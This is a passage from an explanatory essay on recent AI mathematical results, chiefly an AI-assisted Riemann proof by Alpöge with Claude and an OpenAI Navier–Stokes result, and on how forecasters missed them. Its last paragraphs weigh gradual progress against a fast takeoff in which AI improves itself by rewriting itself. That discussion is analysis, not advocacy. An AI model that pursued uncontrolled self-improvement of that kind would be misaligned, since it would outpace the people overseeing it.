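Other results had come in quick succession. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, AI had not solved even a "somewhat famous" problem until exactly six months before Alpöge's release. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, so on that problem, at least, OpenAI's lead over a mathematician at a rival company lasted about two months.

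The Riemann proof also involved more than one AI working alone. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, had announced. Alpöge guided the work towards a promising combination of ideas, and then Claude, he said, "far outpaced me near the finish line". This looks more like Hanson's picture, in which advances build on other people's work, than like a machine that gets far ahead of everyone by rewriting itself.

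Alexander's example combined a feat of pure mathematics with an enormous feat of engineering, as if an AI that could do one could soon do the other. So far, AI's ability in mathematics has not been matched in engineering. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, drew the more worrying conclusion that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the proof could be an early sign of a fast takeoff even though it did not result from one.

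Gradual progress also gave people little warning. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected one in 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not update their predictions, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but not close to 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Sutskever's plan to share less as AI got closer depends on somebody noticing in time, and a laboratory relying on forecasts like these would have thought it had years left.
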